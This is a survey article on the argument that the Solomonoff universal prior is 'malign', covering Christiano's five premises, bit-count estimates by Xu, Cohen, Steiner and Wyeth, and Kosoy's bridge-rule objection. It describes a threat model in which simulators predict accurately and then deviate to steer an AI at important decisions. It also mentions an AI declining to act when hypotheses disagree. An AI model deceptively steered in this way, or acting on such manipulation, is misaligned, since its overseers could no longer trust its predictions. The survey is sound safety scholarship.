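# Arguments that the universal prior is not seriously malign

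## The universal prior and the charge that it is malign

The universal prior is a probability distribution over strings of 0s and 1s. It gives every computer program a weight that halves with each extra bit of length, and a string's probability is the combined weight of all the programs that print it. Ray Solomonoff proposed the idea in 1964 as a general basis for prediction, and Leonid Levin made it mathematically precise a few years later. Solomonoff induction makes predictions by starting with the universal prior and updating on the data seen so far. No computer can do this exactly. Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) reports that advocates have nonetheless presented the method as a solution to the philosophical problem of induction, and that researchers have lately returned to it to try to understand deep learning.

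In 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano published a blog post, *What does the universal prior actually look like?* He argued that some short programs compute whole universes, that some of those universes contain intelligent life, and that this life might have the motive and the means to steer the predictions of anyone who relies on the prior. In this debate, a "malign" prior is one open to such steering. Most of the discussion since then has taken place in posts and comment threads on the forum LessWrong, whose *Malign Prior Arguments* page lists ten posts on the subject, dated 2018 to 2025.

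### Programs, weights and predictions

A program here is a finite string of bits that a machine reads as instructions. The reference machine is a universal Turing machine chosen in advance. Such a machine is an idealized computer that can imitate any other computer when given a suitable program. The description length of a string, or its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes the reference machine print it. A short program can print a million alternating 0s and 1s, but a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly requires a program about as long as the record itself.

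Write $U$ for the reference machine and $\ell(p)$ for the length of a program $p$ in bits. The universal prior gives a string $x$ the probability

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\ \text{begins with}\ x} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

The sum includes every program whose output begins with $x$, except those that only add bits to a shorter program whose output already begins with $x$. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* derives the same quantity as the probability that the reference machine's output begins with $x$ when its program is an endless sequence of fair coin tosses. The tosses begin with any particular 10-bit program with probability $2^{-10}$, which is that program's weight in the sum. The preference for short programs therefore needs no separate assumption.

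An inductor is a person or system that uses the universal prior, or an approximation of it, to predict and decide. After observing $x$, the inductor calculates the probability of each possible next bit by dividing $M(x0)$ and $M(x1)$ by their sum. Suppose that only two programs, one of 10 bits and one of 13, still agree with all the data. (The real sum has infinitely many terms.) Their weights are 1/1024 and 1/8192. If the shorter program prints a 1 next and the longer one prints a 0, the odds are 8 to 1, so the inductor expects a 1 with probability 8/9. If the next bit is a 0 instead, the 10-bit program is ruled out and the 13-bit program has all the remaining weight.

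Those odds depend only on the 3-bit difference in length, so programs of 1,000,010 and 1,000,013 bits would also stand at 8 to 1. The odds also stay the same as long as both programs' output matches the data, so they are still 8 to 1 if the programs first differ after a billion bits. Christiano's argument depends on both facts.

The weights also depend on the reference machine. A program written for one machine will run on another if a translator comes first, so description lengths on two machines can differ by at most the length of the longer translator. That bound is the same for every string, but it can be large, and each bit of it can double or halve a weight. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) therefore treats the universal prior as a collection of priors, one for each reference machine, some of which give a particular program much more weight than others do.

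$M(x)$ can be approximated from below but not computed exactly. The approximation runs all programs in parallel and adds a program's weight to a running total whenever its output turns out to begin with $x$. The total never falls, and it converges to $M(x)$. But nobody can know in general how close it has come, because a program that has printed nothing for a trillion steps may still print $x$, and no general method can tell which programs eventually will.

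A predictor that learns every computable sequence cannot itself be computable, as Sterkenburg shows with a short proof adapted from one that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963. Given any computable predictor, one can build a sequence by choosing, at each step, a bit to which the predictor gave a probability of one half or less. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, but the predictor never learns it. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) counts uncomputability and dependence on the reference machine as the two well-known problems of the approach. The usual replies are that computable approximations exist and that different versions of the prior converge as data accumulate, but Neth argues that these replies are in tension.

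### When a detour is the shortest route

The formula does not include running time. A program that needs longer than the age of the universe to print its first bit gets the same weight as a fast program of the same length. The shortest program that prints a string may therefore compute something that seems unrelated to the string along the way.

Xu illustrates this with an invented programming language, python^10. It is ordinary Python, except that any letter or digit outside quotation marks is dropped unless it appears ten times in a row. To print "Hello, world!" directly, a programmer types ten p's, ten r's and so on through the word "print". But Python has a command, exec, that runs quoted text as ordinary Python code, so the programmer can spell out exec tenfold once and write everything else normally inside quotation marks. This saves only one character for "Hello, world!" (66 instead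 of 67), but it saves nine more for every further letter of code, so nearly every program of any size is shortest when it goes through exec. If python^10 had a security feature that Python lacked, those shortest programs would not have it, because they would really be Python programs.

Xu then considers an inductor that predicts what a person will type next. One program that does so simulates the person and the surrounding room. Another simulates the whole Earth, and a third simulates the entire universe from its beginning and then picks out the typing. The universe may well take fewer bits to specify than the Earth because its initial state was simpler, although finding one typist in it is complicated. A fourth kind of program simulates a different universe whose inhabitants have a reason to simulate ours, and outputs what the person types in their simulation. If that other universe is simpler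 than ours, it could serve as exec, and its inhabitants could alter the output.

### Christiano's argument

In Christiano's example, a camera supplies an AI with a stream of bits. An inductor conditions the universal prior on the stream and uses the predictions to make economically significant decisions. Many programs fit the stream so far. The true hypothesis is the program that specifies the inductor's real universe and picks out the camera's data within it. A simulators' hypothesis is a program that specifies another universe, whose inhabitants output the same data so far but may later output something different. These inhabitants, the simulators, are goal-directed beings who might try to influence an inductor. The argument that they matter has five premises.

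1. Short programs contain universes with life.
2. Some of the inhabitants want influence in universes other than their own.
3. They can find an output channel of their universe and control it.
4. They use the channel to predict an inductor's data accurately until an important decision, and then they deviate.
5. Their hypothesis has as much weight as the true hypothesis, or more.

If all five hold, the inductor's prediction at the important moment is largely whatever the simulators want it to be.

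Premise 1 is supported by the fact that very simple rules can have very complex consequences. A standard example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few fixed rules about their neighbors. A program for a simulated universe has to specify only the laws and the starting state. If life arises when the program runs, it does not make the program longer. Christiano expects that, given enough time, such life would spread until it controlled most of its universe.

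Premise 2 concerns the simulators' motive. In 2021 Christiano retold the argument as a story from their side, in the comments on Cohen's *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like*, a critical reply to the original post. A very old civilization discovers that its physics is an extremely short program in one particular model of computation. It comes to suspect that it exists inside the calculations of an inductor elsewhere, and it devotes a tiny fraction of its resources to affecting that outer world. As an extreme example of what simulators could gain, Xu describes an inductor that is deciding which program to write and run next, and that might write the simulators themselves into existence. Not every civilization has to try. If one in a thousand does, specifying a civilization that tries adds only about 10 bits to the hypothesis, since $2^{10}$ is roughly a thousand.

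An output channel, the subject of premise 3, is where and how a program reads bits from the universe it computes. In the Game of Life, it might be one cell, sampled at a fixed interval. Xu imagines a program that simulates our own universe and, from the year 2100, prints a 1 every hour if there is a cubic meter of iron on the Moon and a 0 otherwise. People who shipped iron to the Moon and back could make that program print anything they liked, but the program is too long to have much weight. Simulators would therefore look for the channels with the shortest descriptions, and could send the same message through many of them at once. But in Christiano's story, the civilization never gets feedback about whether its efforts succeed.

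Christiano divides the conduct described in premise 4 into two stages. He calls the first "getting our foot in the door", in a passage that *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* (nostalgebraist, 2024) quotes at length. In this stage, the simulators search the universes they care about for places where someone uses the universal prior to make important decisions. They pick one of these places at random, favoring more important ones, and output the bits that an inductor there will observe. The second stage is the deviation, when they stop predicting accurately and output what serves their goals. Christiano grants that some simulators would keep predicting honestly forever.

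Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, calls the inductor's universe Predictoria and the simulators' universe Adversaria. The simulators run many simulations of worlds like Predictoria from the point of view of important decision makers, and intervene right after the decisions. The intervention can affect the real Predictoria without occurring there, because an inductor that gives it a substantial probability may already act to please the simulators.

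Xu argues that a deviation need not make a program longer, because nobody writes it into the program, which contains only the laws of a universe, a starting state and an output channel. The simulators themselves come up with the plan to predict well and then deviate. Until they act on it, their output matches the inductor's data, so the data is no evidence for the true hypothesis over theirs.

Most of the difficulty lies in premise 5, which depends on location cost. To predict what a camera will record, a hypothesis needs both a description of a universe and a bridge rule, which specifies where in that universe to read the data and how to turn what is there into bits. Location cost is the number of bits in the bridge rule. For the true hypothesis, the rule has to single out one planet, one device on that planet, and the way the device's electronics encode light, because nothing in physics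 marks out a camera as a special place. The simulators' hypothesis needs a bridge rule too, but the simulators can choose a channel that is easy to describe and copy the camera's data into it.

Wyeth traces the imbalance to Solomonoff induction's assumption that the inductor is not part of the universe it is predicting. Under the prior, the data could come from the inside of a star or a random cloud of dust, so a hypothesis needs extra bits to specify that they come from a decision maker's sensors. Adversaria's inhabitants would care only about decision makers, so their hypothesis can omit many of those bits. Wyeth's remaining question is whether Adversaria's laws of physics take more bits to state than a pointer to one particular predictor in Predictoria.

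Simulators gain a further advantage, which Christiano calls the anthropic update, by choosing which inductors to make predictions for. They can choose only inductors whose decisions matter to them and whose reference machine gives the simulators' own universe a short description, and ignore the rest. They divide their hypothesis's weight among the data streams they imitate, so imitating fewer streams leaves more weight for each. For an inductor they have chosen, the simulators' hypothesis will fit the data remarkably well. The true hypothesis has no comparable restriction and must single out the camera from everything else in its universe, important or not.

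Christiano's post adds an argument about averages over all the data streams, in all universes, that feed important decisions made with a given version of the prior. The distribution of these streams, weighted by importance, is $q$. A predictor's log score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. Averaged over $q$, no predictor can have a better log score than $q$ itself. So if simulators have worked out $q$ and output samples from it, their share of the weight should grow, on average, as data come in, until they deviate. This holds only on average, so the true hypothesis may still do far better on particular streams.

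Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*, from the same year, describes a worry of Eliezer Yudkowsky's about simulations that is related to Christiano's. In this scenario, a remote superintelligence runs so many copies of AIs like yours that your AI cannot tell whether it is one of them, and the most probable explanation of its sense data becomes one that the superintelligence has arranged.

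### Three skeptical conclusions

Whether the prior counts as malign depends on how much of it simulators control. No one disputes that some program in the infinite sum contains scheming beings. Christiano made the much stronger claim that, for an inductor facing a meaningful decision, they are probably the largest component of the prior, perhaps by far. Xu claims only "a non-trivial fraction". Simulators with nine tenths of the weight can dictate a prediction, but simulators with a hundredth can move the probability of an event by at most one percentage point. A skeptic can therefore accept that simulators have some weight, as long as it is small enough. For example, if the true hypothesis is 10 bits ahead of all the simulators' hypotheses combined, the simulators' share is about a thousandth.

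Skeptics also differ over what they conclude, and the debate often fails to distinguish their conclusions. The strongest is that the prior is not malign, so that even an inductor that could compute it exactly would be at little risk. Anyone who holds this has to reject at least one of the five premises or limit what follows from them. The counts of description length, which Christiano and Cohen both attempted, bear on premise 5. Some skeptics, including Cohen, challenge premise 3 by asking what beings inside a program could know about its output. In the exchange with Christiano, Cohen allows these beings only an "extremely limited and imprecise ability to deliberately influence the output".

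Doubts about motive challenge premise 2, which Christiano named in that exchange as the main source of his remaining uncertainty. A related objection grants the motive but holds that simulators with opposed aims would cancel one another out, so the deviations in premise 4 would have no net effect. Theorems about prediction error also bear on premise 4, because simulators lose weight whenever they deviate and predict wrongly, which limits how often they can deviate.

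Another skeptic may accept all five of Christiano's premises but deny that they have practical consequences. On this view, the universal prior is malign, but no real system inherits the problem because no real system computes the prior. Charlie Steiner states this position in the title of a 2022 post, "The Solomonoff prior is malign. It's not a big deal." Xu comes close to it, concluding that the difficulty of computing the prior might make the matter irrelevant in the real world. Arguments for this view compare the prior with finite machines and human reasoners. Vanessa Kosoy rejects the view in a review of Xu's post. She holds that the threat extends to any sufficiently powerful AI that prefers simple explanations and whose hypotheses refer directly to its own observations.

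These two positions are easy to conflate. Wyeth guesses that the universal distribution "probably isn't malign 'in practice'", and gives reasons of both kinds. Adversaria must have simple laws, life that arises fairly early, a great deal of computing power, and inhabitants who care very much about other universes. Each requirement makes Christiano's premises less likely to hold for the prior itself. Wyeth also observes that any robot we could build would have to use an approximation, to which the argument may or may not apply. This second reason would be reassuring even if every premise were true.

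nostalgebraist doubts that the question is well posed at all. The simulators live inside a program, so they can compute only what a program can compute. They cannot evaluate the universal prior, and they cannot simulate anyone who does. Yet premise 4 has them searching for places where someone uses the universal prior, and the anthropic update depends on their finding some. Perhaps they search instead for inductors that use a computable approximation. In that case it is unclear whether influence over the prior gives them any influence over the approximation, which might well favor fast programs and so give little weight to a slow one that computes a whole universe. Uncomputability enters here as an objection to the argument's coherence. It does not show that the prior is safe. According to nostalgebraist, the presentations of the argument never say what the simulators are supposed to be simulating,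 and until someone does, there is no definite claim to accept or reject.

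## Counting bits for the true hypothesis and its rivals

Christiano's fifth premise is that the simulators' hypothesis has at least as much weight as the true hypothesis. Weight depends only on length, so the premise compares two lengths in bits. Nobody has measured either length, but several people have tried to estimate their components, usually in a few lines of a post or comment.

### The ledger

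The clearest statement of the comparison comes from the forum commenter Wei Dai, whom Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* quotes at length. Dai assumes for simplicity that Predictoria and Adversaria have the same laws of physics, $P$, and that both are deterministic and never branch. Only their starting conditions differ. The shortest program for the real Predictoria then has length

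$$K(P) + K(I_P \mid P) + K(\mathrm{Ptr}_P \mid \ldots)$$

and the shortest program for one of Adversaria's simulations of it has length

$$K(P) + K(I_A \mid P) + K(\mathrm{Ptr}_{\mathrm{Sim}} \mid \ldots)$$

$K$ is description length, and $K(a \mid b)$ is the number of bits needed to specify $a$ to a machine that already has $b$. $I_P$ and $I_A$ are the two sets of starting conditions. $\mathrm{Ptr}_P$ points to the inductor's planet, and $\mathrm{Ptr}_{\mathrm{Sim}}$ points to the simulation inside Adversaria. The dots stand for everything earlier in the same line.

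Dai argues that the two totals are nearly equal. The program doesn't need to specify Adversaria's computers or the hidden nanobots its inhabitants use to interfere, because both develop from $I_A$ under the laws $P$. If Adversaria runs a trillion simulations of Predictoria, each with about the same weight as the real one, together they far outweigh it.

Most of the dispute concerns what goes into the last term. The simulators may be simulating a vast number of worlds, and a hypothesis that predicts this inductor's data has to specify which one to read. If they give this inductor 1/1,024 of their output, the hypothesis needs 10 more bits. It also needs bits for motive if only some civilizations try. A ledger for two universes with different laws looks like this:

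| Entry | True hypothesis | Simulators' hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and starting conditions | The inductor's universe | The simulators' universe |
| Where to read | One camera, and how its electronics encode light | An output channel that the simulators chose |
| Motive | Nothing | The fraction of such civilizations that try |
| Whose data | Nothing further | The share of the simulators' effort that goes to this inductor |

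Some of these bits turn up on both sides. Let $F$ be the length of the laws and starting conditions of the inductor's universe, and let $G$ be the location cost of the camera. The true hypothesis then has length $F + G$. Let $S$ be everything in the simulators' column except the last entry. To serve inductors in other universes, the simulators have to decide which universes to simulate. If they favor simple ones to the same degree as the inductor's prior does, the inductor's universe gets a share of about $2^{-F}$, which costs $F$ bits. Within that universe they have to choose among the inductors they care about, which costs a further $G'$ bits. Their hypothesis has length $S + F + G'$, and the true hypothesis is shorter by

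$$S - (G - G')$$

The physics of the inductor's universe cancels out of the comparison. Simulators therefore gain nothing merely from living in a simpler universe than the inductor's, since they still have to pick the inductor's universe out of all those they might simulate. They come out ahead only if they can single out the inductor within its universe using fewer bits than a bridge rule needs, and the saving, $G - G'$, is larger than $S$. Wyeth arrives at this same comparison, between Adversaria's laws and a pointer to one predictor.

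The cancellation need not be exact. Christiano suggests that simulators might have a better way of ranking possible worlds than an arbitrary choice of programming language. They need fewer than $F$ bits to reach the inductor's universe if their ranking puts it higher than the inductor's own reference machine does, and more if their ranking puts it lower.

### Guesses at the entries

Marcus Hutter (2009) estimated the entries for the true hypothesis in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, though his purpose was to compare theories of physics. He argues that a theory of the whole universe is incomplete until it specifies where the observer is. His extreme example is the string that lists the binary numbers in order (1, 10, 11, 100, 101 and so on). A tiny program prints this string, which contains every finite string, including a complete record of our universe. But the address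 of that record is about as long as the record itself, so the program is useless for prediction. Hutter therefore includes the bits needed to specify the observer's location in the length of every theory.

Hutter guesses that a program for the Standard Model of particle physics plus gravity would fill about ten pages, or 20,000 bytes, and that the shortest version might be a tenth as long. The laws would therefore take between 16,000 and 160,000 bits. Specifying one person's location takes only 111 more. If the program sorts all the stars that have ever existed by age, the Sun's number in the list takes 75 bits, Earth's number among eight planets takes 3, and the person's number among 7 billion takes 33.

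This estimate of $G$ is low because it leaves out the outcomes of random quantum events and the way an observer turns the world into data, both of which Hutter sets aside for this calculation. A numbered list of stars also requires a rule for recognizing a star, and lists of planets and people need similar rules. A commenter on Steiner's post used plain coordinates instead. The observable universe contains about $10^{185}$ Planck volumes, which are cubes roughly $10^{-35}$ meters across, and it is about $10^{62}$ Planck times old. Specifying one cube takes about 615 bits and specifying the moment takes about 206, or roughly 820 in total. Coordinates require no recognition rules, and a coarser grid would be enough because a camera is much bigger than a Planck volume.

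Xu takes the Game of Life as a plausible lower bound for the simulators' side. Programmers who compete to write the shortest code have produced versions of it in 6, 32, 39 and 96 bytes, depending on the language. Xu chooses the smallest, arguing that simulators can concentrate on inductors whose reference machine makes their universe short, and reports a friend's opinion that this version contains about 4 bytes of information. He allows 8 bytes for a starting pattern and 2 for an output channel such as "read this cell every so many steps". With the 4-byte figure, the total is 14 bytes, which he rounds to 16, or 128 bits. His range is 10 to 1,000 bytes, or 80 to 8,000 bits.

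The figure for the starting pattern is the weakest of these. Eight bytes can specify any of the roughly $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ patterns in an 8-by-8 square, and Xu guesses that at least one of them eventually leads to intelligent life. In support, he mentions that a pattern of 10 cells can grow forever and that one of 12 cells can copy itself in HighLife, a variant of the game, but growth and copying are a long way from a civilization. The 6-byte program is also in some doubt, because a reader who followed Xu's link found one that appeared to be 32 bytes long. Replacing 4 bytes with 32 would add 224 bits, which is more than Xu's whole central estimate.

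Wyeth explains why the bits in $S$ are hard to reduce. Intelligent life has to evolve in Adversaria without help from the program. If the program had to describe intelligence, a shorter program could use the same description to find the inductor directly. Life also has to arise early, because the program must specify when to start reading, and a typical number as large as $10^{100}$ takes over 300 bits to write down. (Wyeth credits Abram Demski with noticing this.) An instruction to start reading once a civilization has appeared would avoid the large number, but it would again require the program to describe intelligence.

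Xu's answer about timing is that some enormous numbers have very short descriptions. For example, an instruction to start at step $10^{100}$ is hardly longer than one to start at step 0. This helps simulators who survive until one of these easily described steps and know which step it is, but it doesn't let them start whenever they are ready.

The commenter who proposed the coordinates also expected that a universe with enough usable computing power to simulate others would have a very long description, which would grow with the amount of computation the universe had to hold. Steiner replied with a program that runs every possible program by running one step of the first, then one step each of the first two, then one step each of the first three, and so on. This program is short, yet every finite computation eventually takes place inside it, so a universe's size alone need not lengthen its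 description. The commenter still wondered how much computation would have to come before anything the simulators could use.

### The megabyte of data

Xu argues that an inductor facing an important decision will have observed data showing that its universe has observers, that some of them developed the universal prior, that this is one of their few important decisions, and which version of the prior they are using. He estimates that these data amount to a megabyte or more, but concedes that the estimate has "some cart-horse issues". Any program that fits the data must then be at least a million bytes long. His 10 to 1,000 bytes for a universe with simulators are at most a thousandth of that, which leaves plenty of bytes to specify simulators who care about this particular decision.

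A commenter objected that Xu should have compared the simulators with the true hypothesis, which in an orderly universe is much shorter than the raw data. Solomonoff induction works because of this difference in length. The simulators would have to save 10 to 1,000 bytes relative to the true hypothesis to make up for the bytes needed to describe their own universe. The commenter saw two ways they might do so. They might need few bits to locate the data because the decision is important, which the commenter agreed would be malign. Or they might value our universe for its own sake, but the commenter thought that if this saved enough bits, it would be evidence that we live in a simulation.

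Xu replied that the megabyte was the description length of the data, meaning its length after the best possible compression. He also doubted that it made sense to see simulators as competing with a true explanation, any more than the exec version of "Hello, world!" competes with the print version.

The reply answers the complaint about raw data, but it also means that the megabyte doesn't favor either hypothesis. If no explanation of the data can be shorter than a megabyte, then the true hypothesis is at least a megabyte long too. The simulators' weight depends on the difference between the two lengths. If two programs are each about a million bytes long, a difference of 40 bits changes the odds from even to about a trillion to one. The exec analogy doesn't settle how large the difference is, because finding the shortest way to print something in python^10 requires the kind of character count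 that the commenter was asking for.

Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes that use the universal prior have a reference machine that suits a given civilization. By ignoring the rest, the civilization can give a million to a billion times as much weight to each inductor it serves. He also guesses that one decision in a thousand is important, which gives another factor of a thousand. These guesses put the anthropic update at about 30 to 40 bits, a combined factor of a billion to a trillion.

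Xu's lowest estimate for a universe with simulators is 80 bits and his central estimate is 128, so an update of 40 bits still leaves the true hypothesis ahead by at least 40 bits, or about a trillion to one. But Xu's factors start from universes where someone already makes decisions with the universal prior. The simulators may save many more bits by skipping everything in a universe that is not an inductor, and the argument for malignity has to rely mainly on this saving.

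### A trillion copies

Under Dai's argument, running many simulations appears to be enough to cancel the true hypothesis's lead. A trillion is about $2^{40}$, so if Adversaria runs a trillion simulations of Predictoria, a lead of 40 bits would vanish. Dai grants that some civilizations will not run simulations, but thinks the number that the others run would more than make up for the penalty.

But a program has to read its output from a particular place. Suppose a short rule picks out Adversaria's simulations of Predictoria as a group. To read from one of them, the program also needs its number in the group, which takes about 40 bits when there are a trillion. Each simulation therefore has $2^{-40}$ of the weight a single simulation would have under the same rule, and the trillion together have the same weight as that single one. As Wyeth points out in the comments on his post, a civilization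 that runs a trillion simulations doesn't get a trillion times the weight of one that runs a single simulation.

The pointers into a universe form a code in which no pointer is the beginning of another, because the machine has to detect where each pointer ends. In any such code, the pointers' weights $2^{-\ell}$ add up to at most 1. The combined weight of Adversaria's simulations therefore can't exceed the weight of Adversaria's laws and starting conditions, however many simulations it contains.

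Below that limit, the number of simulations can matter. If pointing at a simulation requires 820 bits of raw coordinates, then a trillion simulations at different coordinates together have as much weight as one simulation with a 780-bit pointer. Christiano also mentions a rule that selects whichever sequence appears most often in a universe, which simulators could exploit by making many copies. But one simulation in a place with a 50-bit description would outweigh all trillion at ordinary coordinates, so simulators who understand the prior would look for a conspicuous place before adding more simulations.

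Matolcsi, in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, distinguishes two ways simulators could gain influence. In his own version, an AI that answers questions about the future reasons that simulations of important moments outnumber the real moments, and concludes that it is probably in a simulation. The simulators gain influence by having a large universe and running many simulations. In Christiano's version, they may run only one simulation, and they gain influence because its location and their universe both have very short descriptions. Matolcsi considers the two arguments otherwise the same.

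Matolcsi finds it natural to give simple universes more weight but "very wacky" to give some moments within a universe more weight because they are easier to describe. A friend of his who accepts the idea once joked that humanity greatly benefited our souls by creating the hottest object in the known universe, since it made everyone nearby easier to describe. Finding this absurd is a reason not to use the universal prior, but not a reason to think it safe, because the extra weight for easily described places is part of the prior's definition and lets a single simulation count for so much. Someone who weights moments by number instead avoids Christiano's version of the argument but has to deal with Matolcsi's.

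### Dividing the effort

The same arithmetic applies to simulators who imitate many different inductors. In a forum exchange about whether simulations could influence an AI's behavior, one participant argued that pointing to a simulated AI should take no more bits than pointing to a real one. Pointing to the real AI requires specifying a branch of the universe, a planet, a time and a place. Pointing to the simulated one requires specifying a branch, the planet with the server, and a time and place within the simulation. The other participant replied that this holds only if the simulators have a single simulation to run. If they have $2^N$ to choose from, specifying the right one takes $N$ more bits.

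$N$ depends on how well the simulators can guess which AIs actually arise. The second participant compared the problem to a gas that was once squeezed into the corner of a chamber and has since spread out. Anyone can write down a plausible distribution for where the molecules are now, but it contains far more uncertainty than the distribution obtained by applying the laws of physics to the original, compressed state. Starting from ten minutes ago, when the gas was slightly more compressed, barely helps. To match the precision of physics, the simulators would have to run the universe forward from its beginning. In the ledger, the $F$ bits cancel only for simulators who do that, or something equally good. All others waste part of their effort on inductors that physics would seldom produce, which makes their hypothesis longer. The first participant was unconvinced, and the exchange ended with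 the complaint that they were still talking past each other.

Simulators cannot reduce the total number of bits needed by randomly choosing fewer targets, as Cohen pointed out to Christiano. Suppose they serve only 1 in 128 of the possible inductors. Specifying each chosen inductor then takes 7 fewer bits, but they have a 99% chance of ignoring any given inductor. If other civilizations make different choices, about 1% of them will choose that inductor. Specifying that the simulators belong to that 1% adds back the 7 bits.

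A restriction helps only if the inductor was certain to satisfy it. A restriction to important decision makers meets this condition, at least for an inductor with an important decision to make. Christiano therefore held that the relevant number is just the logarithm of the number of predictions the simulators want to influence. If the inductor's universe contains a billion such predictions, $G'$ is 30 bits.

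### Steiner's comparison

Steiner works through the whole comparison in a 2022 post. He was skeptical at first because he expected the complicated worlds that simulators might target to far outnumber the simple worlds that could produce simulators. The calculation changed his mind, and he was about 85% confident in the result.

Steiner estimates that a person who lives 80 years and takes in 10 million bits a second accumulates about $10^{16}$ bits of sense data. The Earth has about $10^{51}$ electrons, so a program that recorded the state of each would need about $10^{51}$ bits, 35 orders of magnitude more than the data it was supposed to compress. A short program for the data therefore can't begin with a raw description of the Earth. It has to simulate the universe from simple laws, which he thinks might take only a few hundred bits, and then find the observer.

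For simplicity, Steiner takes the observer to be a computer. Describing its architecture takes at most a few thousand bits, whereas a human would need about $10^8$ bits of functional DNA. Instead of listing the computer's memories, the program needs only a code long enough to distinguish this computer from every other one with the same architecture. That code may be very long, because on the interpretation Steiner uses, quantum physics produces a vast number of branches with slightly different histories. A person listening to the random clicks of a Geiger counter would take in $10^8$ bits in a few years, and each of those bits distinguishes between branches.

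The simulators' program consists of a universe with unlimited computing power, a rule for reading from its most conspicuous places, and a code for the observations they want to continue. Steiner judges that their universe and the true one are about equally complex and that the reading rules favor the simulators slightly, so the comparison depends almost entirely on the two codes. The true hypothesis has to pick the observer out from all similar observers, while the simulators only have to consider those who use Solomonoff induction to make decisions.

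If someone uses Solomonoff induction only once in the universe, the simulators need almost no bits beyond those for the universe itself, and they control the prediction. If every observer of the same kind uses it, the simulators need as many bits to single out one observer as the true hypothesis does. They also need extra bits to specify their own universe, so the prediction is probably safe. Steiner adds an exception for the first person in a universe to find a working Solomonoff inductor and base a crucial decision on it, who is easy to single out however many people use one later. The danger is greater if that person has never heard of the argument and will predictably trust the answer.

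An inductor may rarely be used only once. The quantum branches that make the observer's code so long should also multiply the users, since a laboratory that runs the inductor in one branch will run it on slightly different data in countless others. Steiner does not count these extra users. If the simulators also have to distinguish among those branches, both hypotheses need most of the $10^8$ or more bits, so those bits cancel. That leaves a smaller and less certain comparison between $S$ and the number of bits needed to find inductors as a class.

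Steiner nonetheless considers the result a curiosity, since nobody is running the simulators' program. The approximations in use, such as neural networks trained by gradient descent, don't account for things they can't simulate. An AI that tried to work out what the simulators wanted by abstract reasoning would have little evidence to use, because it is hard to know how their preferences would affect the output without running their universe. He also says his calculation may be wrong, since there could be some clever way to write the laws of physics around an observer that would make the true hypothesis shorter than he supposes.

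### Who gets the observer for free

The case for malignity thus depends on a large value of $G - G'$. Wyeth expects simulators to make this difference large by ignoring everything except decision makers. Kosoy's review of Xu's post illustrates this with a story in which wizards summon a being of godlike intelligence to save their world. The being learns the world's laws but can't use them to explain why it is itself and not a milkmaid or a clump of water in the sea. The hypothesis that simulators are interested in it would explain this. Kosoy concludes that such hypotheses can be astronomically more likely than the true one for a reasoner whose hypotheses refer directly to its own observations.

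A comment on Wyeth's post describes simulators whose hypothesis takes even fewer bits. They might live in the distant future of Predictoria itself, where records of what people once fed to the inductor may survive. Their hypothesis would need only one universe, so $S$ would shrink to the bits needed to specify an output channel and a motive. They would also have the real data and would not have to guess which inductors arise.

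Wyeth also argues that the simulators' lead cannot be very large. The true hypothesis has to include some description of what an intelligent observer is. If Adversaria's laws produce intelligent life that fills its universe, specifying those laws already provides most of that description. A program could run Adversaria, extract a general notion of intelligence from it, and use that notion to find decision makers in the inductor's universe. Nobody in Adversaria would influence what this program prints. It would be longer than the simulators' hypothesis only by the instructions for extracting and applying the notion, minus whatever it saves by not needing a civilization that wants to interfere. Wyeth concludes that Adversaria doesn't drastically beat the alternatives, but he doesn't estimate the length of the extra instructions, and 20 bits of them would give the simulators odds of a million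 to one.

Cohen tried to put numbers on a similar idea. The benign rival he considered is a program that conditions the universal prior directly on the data being important to decision makers. It would get the whole benefit of the anthropic update without any simulators. He gave Christiano the following estimates, in bits. The ranges are his 50% intervals for where his estimates would end up after an hour of work.

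| Step | Estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed beings emerge | 18 | 10–50 |
| The program has not yet begun its output | 18 | 10–30 |
| The beings guess correctly how to control the output | 40 | 18–150 |
| They decide to imitate important inductors | 15 | 8–35 |
| They decide to deviate | 5 | 1–12 |
| **All five steps** | **96** | |
| **Direct program for the anthropic update** | **30** | 18–100 |

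On these figures, the honest program is 66 bits shorter, so the simulators get almost no weight. Cohen later lowered the 40-bit figure to 25, which still leaves the honest program 51 bits shorter.

Christiano disputed both columns of the comparison. The 15 and 5 bits for motive together imply that only one civilization in a million tries, which he found surprisingly low though "not totally indefensible". His main reply was that Cohen's honest program, which searches possible worlds for important predictors, must contain a definition of an important predictor. Simulators could instead leave a signal that is much easier to define, so a program that searched for the signal would be shorter. Cohen first guessed that the two searches would differ in length by only 8 to 15 bits, but Christiano thought the comparison was not close.

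After their exchange, a skeptic only has to show that some honest program is shorter than the simulators', even if the plain true hypothesis, with all the bits it needs to specify location, is not. Honest programs can use the same shortcuts as simulators. Christiano's argument therefore needs a shortcut that simulators can use better than any honest program can, and he suggests a deliberately placed signal.

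### Taking bridge rules away

Since the simulators' advantage comes from bridge rules, one might try to do without such rules. Kosoy has developed a theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, in which hypotheses describe the physical world without singling out an observer's point of view. In her exchange with Christiano, she argued that this would remove the astronomical advantage of malign hypotheses, though not the hypotheses themselves. A simple precaution might then be enough, such as having an AI decline to act whenever hypotheses with substantial weight disagree about what will happen.

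Christiano agreed that removing bridge rules removes one advantage but denied that it solves the problem. Such a precaution fails once malign hypotheses have more than 99.9999999% of the weight, so a good hypothesis has to be within about 30 bits of them, since $2^{-30}$ is roughly one in a billion. Christiano thought that the simulators' freedom to choose whom to influence would still give them an advantage of more than 30 bits. He thought that ruling them out would require changing how the agent makes decisions, so that it evaluates its actions by their consequences everywhere instead of predicting its own next observation.

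Kosoy asked where the remaining bits were supposed to come from. Without bridge rules, a hypothesis only has to explain the laws of physics, and she saw nothing about those laws that the simulators explain and the true hypothesis doesn't. As an example of what would count, she suggested that the precise value of the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, might turn out to be the value that simulators prefer to simulate. An AI that then took simulators seriously would be reasoning correctly, in her view, because it would have ordinary evidence for them.

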